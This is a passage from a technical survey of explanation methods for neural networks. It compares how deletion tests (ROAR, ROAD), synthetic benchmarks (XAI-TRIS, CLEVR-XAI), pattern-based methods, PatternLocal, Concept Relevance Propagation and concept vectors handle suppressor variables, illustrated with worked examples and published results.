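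ROAR can also miss a feature's importance when another feature carries the same information. If two features are identical, deleting one doesn't reduce a retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model depended on it completely. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, whether they were chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT.

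### The shape of the deleted area

Deleting pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can see where pixels are missing. If a map traces the outline of a bird, deleting its top-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network may recognise the species from the hole. A random ranking leaves no such clue, which may be one reason it beat real methods. Rong and colleagues proposed a variant of the test called ROAD in 2022 to reduce this effect.

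Another bias affects both versions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs without using any information from the model. A retrained network was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% accurate when the deleted half was a random rectangle. Deleting a rectangle removes pixels together with their neighbours, so the network can't use the neighbours to fill in the gaps.

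They then blurred the maps of existing methods before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the model, because the filter uses only the finished map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Another simple filter, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Even among unblurred maps, the smoothness of the deleted area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the paper's own maps made them score as well as Grad-CAM's, which had scored slightly better before.

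This weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. Their maps may still be good, because the information is often in the object. But a ROAR score alone can't show how much of their lead comes from the model and how much from compact shapes. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the test and reporting the smoothness of each map next to its score.

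### Images with a known signal

Researchers who generate their own images know which pixels contain the signal, so they don't have to delete pixels to test a method. In their linear benchmark, Wilming and colleagues used pictures laid out like Haufe's simulated 8 × 8 sensor grid, with the signal in the two left corners and a distractor in the two upper corners. They added correlated noise everywhere, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers. They counted a pixel as important if the signal affected it.

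Their main score is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel ranks above a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Result when the signal was strong |
|---|---|
| Haufe's pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to perfect |
| SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| LIME, permutation importance | about 0.6 |

Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left corner, which contains signal but no distractor. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that every informative pixel also contained the distractor, the methods that assign importance to suppressors became less precise. The pattern-based methods still performed best.

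This success is partly due to the benchmark's design, which defines importance by the kind of association that patterns estimate. The experiment still shows that the estimate works with 800 training pictures and realistic amounts of noise.

Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for single pictures looked like the average map and hardly resembled the pictures. This has to happen for a linear model, because the estimated signal is a fixed direction times the output, so the maps for two pictures can differ only in strength and sign. The benchmark doesn't penalise this limitation, because its signal is always in the same place.

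### When the signal moves

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the idea to non-linear problems. They generated 40,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels for each combination of task and background. Each picture's class depends on two four-block shapes, a T and an L.

| Task | What determines the class | PatternNet and PatternAttribution |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | strong |
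| MULT | the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it | weaker than on LIN, better than on RIGID |
| RIGID | a T or an L anywhere, in any of four orientations | weak |
| XOR | both shapes appear, with the same sign or with opposite signs | strong with white noise |

The backgrounds were white noise (every pixel varies independently), heavily smoothed white noise, or photographs from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network for every task, plus a linear model for LIN. They compared 16 explanation methods, including both pattern methods, Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients and LRP. One score is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the shapes. Another measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shapes.

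No method was best across all the tasks. In their discussion, Clark and colleagues call the pattern methods the best on XOR, but in their detailed results they report an outright win on that task only for PatternAttribution, by the first score, in the fully connected network with white noise. They left out the pattern methods for convolutional networks on XOR because those networks had trouble converging in the software the methods required.

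The difference between fixed and moving shapes is expected, because a neuron's positive pattern blends everything that activates it. If a neuron responds to a shape in any of ten separate places, only a tenth of the pattern's importance falls in the right place for any one picture. The pattern itself can't narrow down the location, though other neurons can. On LIN, by contrast, a fixed map of both shapes is exactly right, because Clark and colleagues count both locations as important in every picture. They do so because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

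Smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because background pixels next to a shape now contain the same noise as pixels inside it. The models used these background pixels to cancel the noise inside the shape. The linear model's accuracy on LIN rose from 89.7% with white noise to 100% with smoothed noise, even though the signal was weaker, because smooth noise is much easier to cancel. Most explanations got worse, as expected if the methods assign importance to the pixels that the model uses for cancelling.

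A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the model at all, beat nearly every explanation method on RIGID and XOR when the background was smooth. This is largely because heavy smoothing leaves the background without sharp edges, so the shape is the only sharp thing in the picture. On RIGID, Clark and colleagues also had to make the shapes stand out strongly before the models reached the required accuracy of 80%, and they advise caution about those results. An edge detector would fail if the picture also contained a sharp shape unrelated to the class. A method that loses to the filter has done a poor job of locating an easily visible object, though the filter's win doesn't show that it explains anything.

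Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS again in 2025, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions. The scans are closer to a medical task because the lesions have irregular shapes and appear against anatomical backgrounds. They tuned every method on separate validation images before the final comparison. Newer work doesn't always include signal methods. At a 2026 workshop, Song and colleagues presented experiments on gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, but not Guided Backpropagation or PatternNet.

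### Finding the object in a question

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each showing 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. A 12-layer network answers questions about the scenes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 simple questions, only one object matters, and a good map should mark that object rather than everything visible.

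The table gives average results for the simple questions that the network answered correctly. The first score is the share of the map's total that lies on the target object. Arras and colleagues calculated the second by taking as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and finding the share that fell inside it.

| Method | Share of total on the object | Share of top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
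| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Several of these CLEVR-XAI results contradict earlier tests. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random scores in ROAR but did well here. VarGrad far outperformed SmoothGrad in ROAR but was no better here. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation checks but came last here. Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR and the randomisation checks are too far from the original prediction task, because they change the model or the images, whereas CLEVR-XAI changes neither.

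That is a real advantage, but the scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. Arras and colleagues enlarged Grad-CAM's coarse map to the size of the picture, which made it spill over the edges of small objects. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's second score rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's.

The baseline matters even more for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, which Hooker and colleagues used in ROAR, the method scored only 0.27 on both CLEVR-XAI measures. The table shows its results with the average colour as the baseline, which is grey because most of each picture is grey. Much of the background then scores zero, as pixels that match the baseline always do. Part of the disagreement between ROAR and CLEVR-XAI therefore comes from comparing Integrated Gradients results that use different baselines.

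Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for every method on the benchmark itself, so the table shows what each method can achieve when the right answers are available for tuning. Users don't have those answers for their own photographs. With the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors suggested, the first score would have been at least 0.10 lower for both SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

### Different tests measure different things

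Tuning and image resolution explain some of the disagreement, but much of it would remain if every researcher used the same settings.

| Test | What it measures | What helps a method by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | model behaviour: how the output changes without certain pixels | measuring effects on the output, as many attribution methods do, including the effects of suppressors |
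| ROAR and ROAD | information in the dataset: how well a model can do without certain pixels | marking compact areas, whichever family the method belongs to |
| Linear benchmark and XAI-TRIS | statistical association: whether the marked pixels vary with the class | using the data's covariances, as PatternNet and PatternAttribution do, if the signal stays in place |
| CLEVR-XAI | object location: whether the map marks the right object | giving the plain background no score and drawing sharp boundaries |

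Suppressors show that these differences can't all be errors. Marking a suppressor raises a map's score in a deletion test but lowers it on XAI-TRIS. CLEVR-XAI barely tests how methods treat suppressors, because every scene has the same plain background, which gives the model little noise to cancel. So LRP's high score there is compatible with its moderate score in the linear benchmark, where it gave credit to the distractor.

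Each measure could also serve as an explanation method. For example, deleting each pixel in turn and mapping how much the output falls would produce an explanation that does very well in a deletion test. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of explanation can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance, so they doubt that deletion tests can replace data with a known answer. But their own benchmark is circular in the same way, because a map of each pixel's association with the class would do very well on LIN without explaining any particular model.

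It also matters who designs a test, because researchers who believe in a definition of importance are likely to build both their methods and their tests around it. Kindermans and colleagues found that PatternAttribution did best, and Müller, who helped to develop it, also worked on the linear benchmark where it did best. Samek helped to invent LRP and to design CLEVR-XAI, where LRP did best. There is no sign of unfairness in this, and Clark and colleagues, including Haufe, who introduced the pattern formula, reported that pattern methods did poorly on RIGID.

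A fairer comparison would apply several of these measures to the same networks, with the same settings for each method. XAI-TRIS would be a good starting point because it includes the pattern methods and their main alternatives, and its images contain suppressors. Adding a deletion test would show directly how often a method improves its score on one measure by assigning credit that is scored as false on the other.

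## Can signal and attribution methods be combined?

PatternAttribution already combines signal and attribution methods, because it uses a signal estimate learned from data in an attribution rule. However, it assigns no attribution to inputs once a network's output has levelled off, and it requires patterns and backward rules for every layer. A method from 2020 deals with the first problem and one from 2025 with the second. Both still give a single score per input, and both lose something that earlier methods had. Other researchers present the two kinds of information separately, showing a picture of what a neuron responds to next to a number for how much that neuron contributed.

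### Adding patterns to Integrated Gradients

In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle replace the ordinary gradient in Integrated Gradients with the modified one from PatternAttribution:

score_i = (x_i − x'_i) / m × Σ_k ∂ᵖf(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂x_i

The sum runs over m equally spaced points on the line from the baseline x' to the input x. The symbol ∂ᵖ stands for a gradient calculation that first multiplies each weight by the matching entry of its neuron's positive pattern.

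Their stress test joins the two small examples that exposed the weaknesses of the parent methods. The input is (z + e, e), with z between −2 and 2 and e as noise, and the network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ + x₂)

The network cancels the noise, and its output stays at 1 once z exceeds 1. A method passes if it assigns credit to the first input, even where the output is flat, and no credit to the second input.

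Suppose z = 1.5 and e = 0.2, so the input is (1.7, 0.2). The output is 1, compared with 0 at a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients from the distractor, (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the line from the baseline to the input, x₁ − x₂ rises from 0 to 1.5. The function stops increasing when this difference reaches 1, so it is flat for the last third of the line. The average gradient is therefore two thirds of (1, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives the first row. PatternAttribution uses only the end point, where the inactive ReLU blocks everything. In the hybrid, the patterns change the gradient from (1, −1) to (1, 0) where the function slopes, so the second input's score is zero.

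The hybrid passes the test, but its scores add up to 1.13 although the output changed by only 1. The extra 0.13 comes from the first input, which contains noise of 0.2 as well as the signal of 1.5. The hybrid multiplies that input's gradient by both. Integrated Gradients has the same error, but the second input's score of −0.13 cancels it in the total.

Where nothing saturates, the hybrid does worse than PatternAttribution. For the linear model with input (0.6, 0.1), PatternAttribution gives the ideal (0.5, 0) and the hybrid gives (0.6, 0). The hybrid multiplies by the raw input, whereas PatternAttribution multiplies by the output, from which the filter has already removed the noise. Multiplying by the raw input also puts the hybrid's scores in the wrong units. Measuring the inputs of the stress test in millimetres instead of centimetres would raise the first score from 1.13 to 11.3 without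 changing the output. A deletion test can't detect this problem because the pixels within a photograph would still be ranked in the same order.

Starting at the distractor, as in the last row of the table, avoids both faults but requires estimating the distractor in each image.

The hybrid can give equivalent networks different scores, a possibility Schwarzenberg and Castle leave open. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals the linear model x₁ − x₂ for every input. At (−0.4, 0.1), with a zero baseline, the hybrid gives (−0.4, 0) for the linear model and (0, 0) for the ReLU network. The ReLU network's scores are zero because only its second hidden neuron is active at this input, and the output neuron's positive pattern has a zero for that neuron. Integrated Gradients gives (−0.4, −0.1) for both.

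### How the hybrid did on photographs

Schwarzenberg and Castle repeated the image degradation test of Kindermans and colleagues on VGG-16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, comparing the hybrid with nine other methods and a random order. The random order did worst, followed by the plain gradient. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients came next, close together, and then VarGrad. Five methods did better than these, with similar results: the squared version of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (which draws its baselines from the data), Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution. The hybrid lowered the network's confidence fastest.

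PatternAttribution won the original test by a large margin, but against few competitors. In this test, Guided Backpropagation did about as well, even though it uses no learned patterns.

Schwarzenberg and Castle call the ranking definitive only for methods without adjustable settings. They ran both versions of Integrated Gradients with 25 steps and a baseline of zero, which is mid-grey for pixels scaled to between −1 and 1. VarGrad and SmoothGrad depend on how much noise the user adds, and different amounts might have changed their ranks. Schwarzenberg and Castle also acknowledge that researchers dispute the degradation test, and they did not check whether the maps change when the model's weights change.

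The hybrid may do poorly in such a check because it could inherit a weakness from each method. At every point on the line, it sends the score back through the same products of weights and patterns that made PatternAttribution lose information about the later layers of VGG-16. It then multiplies the result by the input, the step that keeps the outline of a bird visible in Integrated Gradients maps of randomised networks. Only an experiment can show how severe these weaknesses would be in the hybrid.

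### PatternLocal and the size of the neighbourhood

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, fits a linear surrogate that imitates the network near one input, then applies the pattern formula to the surrogate's output, ỹ. This second step is also a regression. It finds the vector a that minimises

average of K(x) ‖x − a ỹ‖² + λ‖a‖²

over the training examples. The weighting K(x), called a kernel, is largest for examples close to the input being explained. The surrogate predicts the output from the inputs, while this regression predicts the inputs from the output, so an input that doesn't move with ỹ gets a score near zero.

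This penalty divides every score by the same number, which depends on λ, so the choice of λ can't affect which regions stand out. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried a penalty on absolute values, which can set small scores to exactly zero.

In their three-variable example, the label depends on the signals in x₁ and x₂ together, and x₃ is a suppressor. Its score vanishes with the covariances of the whole dataset but partly returns in a small neighbourhood. A short calculation that is not in their paper shows how much the width of the kernel matters. Suppose the data follow a bell-shaped distribution and the kernel is a bell curve of width h. Multiplying two bell curves adds their exponents, so their inverse covariance matrices add up as well. The covariance matrix of the neighbourhood is therefore

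(Cov(x)⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. When h is large, the second term disappears and the whole dataset's covariance remains. When h is small, the second term dominates and the result approaches h² times the identity. Multiplying the surrogate's weights by that only rescales them, so the suppressor returns. The table uses the same input and variances as before, with surrogate weights proportional to (2, 1, −1), and scales every pattern so that its first entry is 2.

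| Kernel width h | Pattern |
|---|---|
| unlimited | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1.12, −0.09) |
| 1 | (2, 1.27, −0.36) |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.19, −0.65) |
| 0.1 | (2, 1.01, −0.98) |

PatternLocal removes the suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide compared with the spread of the data. Gjølbye and colleagues simulated 2,500 examples and found that x₃ received almost no importance, as this formula predicts for a wide kernel.

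The formula also assumes that the weighted examples have an average of zero. If they aren't centered first, a very narrow kernel gives a pattern proportional to the input itself, here (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), whatever the model does.

Gjølbye and colleagues tune the neighbourhood widths of the surrogate and the second regression separately. A user can therefore estimate the covariances over a wide neighbourhood and still fit the surrogate close to the input, where it needs to approximate the network. This works if the noise has the same structure everywhere, as it does in the example. If the noise mixes differently in different parts of the data, a wide neighbourhood averages over structures that don't apply to the input being explained, and a narrow one brings the suppressor back into the explanation.

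### Does PatternLocal look at one feature at a time?

Martin and Haufe argue that PatternLocal and similar remedies amount to fitting each feature to the target separately, and that such scores miss features that are informative only together. This objection applies to patterns computed over a whole dataset, but only partly to PatternLocal. In the three-variable example, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is informative about the label. PatternLocal still gives both credit because the surrogate captures their interaction near the input before the second regression.

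PatternLocal violates the association criterion if one applies the criterion to the whole dataset, because it gives credit to two features that are each independent of the label. For most purposes, it is right to credit them. The suppressor x₃ is also independent of the label, so association with the label can't distinguish it from the other two features. Unlike them, x₃ doesn't vary with the surrogate's output.

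PatternLocal gives credit to inputs that the model ignores. If a fourth input were an exact copy of x₁ and the model gave it no weight, the copy would get the same score as x₁. Multiplying each entry of the pattern by the surrogate's weight for that input, as PatternAttribution does for single neurons, would remove the copy's credit. With an unlimited width, the three original inputs would then get shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. As published, PatternLocal is a signal method built on an attribution method, and its scores don't add up to the model's output.

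### Results on shapes and brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three XAI-TRIS tasks, with white or smoothed noise, and used 200 trials per dataset to tune each method that had adjustable settings. On XOR, and on RIGID with white noise, PatternLocal beat all the alternatives. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it clearly beat the other explanation methods, but the Sobel and Laplace edge filters matched or beat it. The comparison left out PatternNet and PatternAttribution, so it doesn't show whether PatternLocal improves on them.

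The best evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppressors comes from an XOR experiment in which the share of smoothed noise rose from zero to one while the signal strength stayed fixed. Every other method got worse, but PatternLocal remained stable. Suppressors can't explain the whole advantage, though, because in the example maps PatternLocal's improvement was most visible with white noise, which has no suppressors. The pixels of a shape vary together, so multiplying by the covariances probably spreads credit from a few pixels to the whole shape, which improves these scores.

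The second benchmark consists of brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. A network has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels, because there were only 2,500 training images for 16,384 pixels. In the table, "distance" measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of importance outside them. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

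| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

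When all scores were counted, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to many moderate scores spread over irrelevant superpixels, and consider it more realistic to count only the top scores because people look at the regions that stand out. On the top scores, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients still put far more of its importance on the lesions, although its results varied greatly between images. The brain scan results show an improvement over LIME, the method PatternLocal starts from, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

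The published version adds a test on scalp recordings of people imagining movements. Gjølbye and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as physiologically plausible. Plausibility is a weaker standard than matching known lesions, because nobody knows the correct map for these recordings.

### Removing the correlations first

Pattern methods correct an explanation after training, whereas Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried changing the data before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of whitened data is therefore the identity, so for a linear model Haufe's formula gives a pattern that points in the same direction as the filter, which is the model's weights.

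Whitening causes a problem because it mixes the features. In Wilming and colleagues' two-feature problem, where x₂ is a suppressor, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). After sphering, a common form of whitening that keeps each new feature close to an old one, they are proportional to about (1, −0.37). The second weight is still nonzero because the new second feature contains some of x₁, and so some information about the label. Crediting the new feature is therefore correct, but it would be misleading to read this as credit for x₂.

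Of the five transformations that Clark and colleagues examined, only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero in this problem. Partial regression replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others. The first feature becomes x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best classifier, so the model gives the second feature no weight. The prediction still depends on x₂, but an explanation of the transformed features doesn't show this, so a technician looking for a faulty sensor would overlook x₂.

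Clark and colleagues trained new models on whitened versions of small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise, then applied 16 explanation methods. Sphering and two closely related transformations raised the average scores almost to the level seen with white noise. Partial regression helped less, although it was the only one that worked in the two-feature problem. With many pixels, what remains of each one after regression depends on all the others, and some of the signal can end up in the background. The benefit also varied a lot between explanation methods and models. Because the approach requires a new model, it can't explain one already in use.

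Another extension keeps the data and restricts the model to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. These curves are considered easy to read, but like linear weights they can give importance to suppressors. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025) applies activation patterns to these models. Its method, PatternGAM, rejects suppressor effects for non-linear features too.

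### Pairing feature pictures with attributions

Whatever scores it uses, a heat map over pixels can mark a dog's head without showing whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the colour. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, therefore attributed predictions to hidden neurons instead of pixels and paired each neuron with a picture of what it responds to.

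Feature visualisation starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some of the resulting pictures resemble floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. For a given photograph, one can then compute each neuron's attribution to a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. A channel is the set of neurons that apply the same detector across the image. Adding up the attributions in a channel shows, for instance, how much the floppy-ear detector supported "Labrador retriever".

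A layer has hundreds of channels, too many for a person to examine, so Olah and colleagues also group them automatically. The user can choose a grouping that preserves the activations to study what the network detected, the gradients to study what would change its behaviour, or the attributions to study what caused the present output. These options closely match the division into signal, function and attribution, except that activations can contain distractor as well as signal.

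Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so no single picture describes them. They also doubt the attribution methods of the time, but consider attribution between neighbouring layers reliable because the relation there is nearly linear, apart from possible "technicalities about correlated inputs". The two-input model shows that correlated inputs can make even these attributions misleading. If two channels have activations of 0.6 and 0.1 and the next neuron has weights of (1, −1), their attributions are 0.6 and −0.1. The user would see the second channel's picture labelled as evidence against the class, although that channel only cancels noise in the first.

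### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build the same kind of pairing on layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, CRP, treats each channel of a hidden layer as a concept and lets relevance pass only through the channels that the user selects:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × [j is selected] × R_j

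This is the z-rule except for the bracket, which is 1 for selected channels and 0 for the rest. Here z_j is the sum of the contributions to neuron j.

Suppose a "fur" neuron has an activation of 3, with 2 coming from pixel A and 1 from pixel B. An "eye" neuron has an activation of 1, all from pixel B. The class score is the sum of the two activations.

| Map | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
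| Ordinary relevance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Through "fur" only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Through "eye" only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary map gives both pixels the same score. The conditional maps show that pixel B contributed to two concepts and that fur mattered three times as much as eyes. The conditional maps add up to the ordinary map, so the method preserves any completeness the underlying rules have.

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate what a channel stands for with real photographs from a dataset, choosing those in which the channel has the highest relevance for a class. The usual choice is the photographs that activate the channel most, but a strong activation isn't always useful to the network. In VGG-16, some channels supported the class "safe" at the position of a faint watermark. The photographs with the highest activations suggested that these channels detect white strokes, while those with the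 highest relevance showed written characters. One of the channels responded to similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. It also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could harm the model.

Another of their examples shows the difference between signal and attribution inside a network. Several channels respond to buttons, and their activations look partly alike in photographs of both laptops and remote controls, so anyone comparing only activations would take the channels for duplicates. But their relevance differs, because channels for round buttons support "remote control" and count against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts does the opposite.

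Since CRP uses the backward rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, the convergence found by Sixt and colleagues may affect it too. If so, the maps of two channels could differ mainly because the channels were active in different places, not because they used different details there. The relevance of a whole channel is less likely to be affected when the channel is near the output, because the score has passed back through few layers. The reference photographs also supply information that a converged map would lack.

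### A user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. For each explanation method, 25 participants recruited online saw explanations for images with the border and had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction. Participants who guessed would be right half the time.

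| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw CRP explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any of the four alternatives, which included Integrated Gradients, SHAP and ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Those who saw CRP explanations rated them the least clear, possibly because they contained more to take in. So neither confidence nor perceived clarity was a good guide to whether an explanation helped.

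The study doesn't show which part of CRP made the difference, since participants saw both conditional maps and reference photographs. They also knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier than finding an unknown fault. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Participants still blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases in which it had no influence.

### Other pairings

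Researchers have since applied CRP beyond photographs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses it on a network that makes predictions for different cell types from DNA sequences. The conditional maps show which bases contribute to the prediction for a given cell type through a given unit, so the researchers can compare the same unit across cell types.

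*Summit* (2019) combines activations and attributions from thousands of images of one class into a graph showing how simpler features contribute to more complex ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts feature visualisation from the photograph being explained instead of from noise, and strengthens whatever a given neuron responds to in it. The altered photograph is meant to show both where the feature is and what it is. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) arranges images on a flat map according to their attributions for a single feature and draws a picture for each position, which reveals different ways of exciting or inhibiting that feature.

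### What each combination gives up

| Combination | Do the scores add up to the output? | Does it need training data? | Must inputs be aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients | no | once, to fit the patterns | no |
| PatternLocal | no | for every explanation | yes |
| Whitening | yes, for the transformed features, if the attribution method is complete | to fit the transformation and a new model | yes |
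| Feature pictures with activation times gradient | only approximately | no | no |
| CRP | yes, apart from any share given to biases | only for the reference photographs | no |

Inputs are aligned when the same position represents the same thing in each one. Brain scans in a standard view and scalp recordings with fixed electrodes are aligned. In ordinary photographs, the pixel that shows an eye in one picture may show grass in the next, so the covariance between two positions carries little information about either. Gjølbye and colleagues write that PatternLocal is limited by its need for aligned inputs and for representative training examples near each input, which may be hard to get when the data are private.

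CRP and the feature pictures avoid this requirement because their units are detectors that work at any position. But they don't address suppressors, which can occur among channels as easily as among pixels. The selection step in CRP works with any rule that passes relevance back layer by layer, so it could use PatternAttribution's rule. That would assign no relevance to channels that only cancel noise, but it would again lose information about later layers.

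## Does the distinction apply to concepts inside a network?

The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to a network's hidden layers, which many researchers now study instead of its inputs. They look for concept directions, which are vectors in one layer's activations that represent a property people understand, such as whether a photograph contains a timestamp. The distinction applies because a layer's activations, like the pixels of a photograph, are a list of numbers from which later layers compute the output. The filter is the direction that most accurately predicts the concept from the activations, and the pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

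### Probes and differences of means

To find a concept direction, researchers collect examples with and without the concept and record a layer's activations z for each. Some then train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Others subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

The probe's weights are a filter, and the difference of means is a pattern. Let t be 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others, with both groups equally large, and suppose

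z = t v + n

where v is the concept's direction and n is everything else in the activations, independent of t and zero on average. The group averages are v and −v, so their difference is 2v, which points along the pattern. A probe fitted by least squares has the weights Cov(z)⁻¹Cov(z, t), and Cov(z, t) equals v because t has a variance of 1. Therefore

w = Cov(z)⁻¹ v

This is Haufe's formula in reverse. If two neurons have activations (t + e, e), where e is noise with variance 1, the difference of means is (2, 0). The covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so the probe's weights are (1, −1), as in the two-input model.

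Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that filter and pattern coincide only when the activations vary equally in every direction. That is the condition for them to coincide for every possible concept. For a single concept, as for a single neuron, they coincide if multiplying by the covariance matrix leaves the filter's direction unchanged. For example, with the activations (t, 3e), the second neuron varies much more than the first, but filter and pattern both lie along (1, 0).

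The difference of means has its own weakness, because it relies on n being independent of the concept. Suppose a second concept has direction u and correlation r with the first, and both have variance 1. Half the difference of means is then v + r u. For example, if timestamps appear mostly on pictures of melanoma, the "timestamp" direction points partly towards melanoma. Researchers can avoid this by using pairs of examples that differ only in the concept.

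### Pattern-based concept vectors

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. The paper proves that, for a concept that is either present or absent, this equals the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it.

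They also prove that classifier weights can diverge from the concept's direction for two reasons. The first is the scale of the activations. If a neuron's activations become γ times larger, its entry in the concept direction grows by a factor of γ, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by the same factor. For example, if the concept direction and the weights are both (1, 1), making the first neuron's activations ten times larger changes the direction to (10, 1) and the weights to (0.1, 1), and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.2. The second reason is correlated noise, as in the two-input model.

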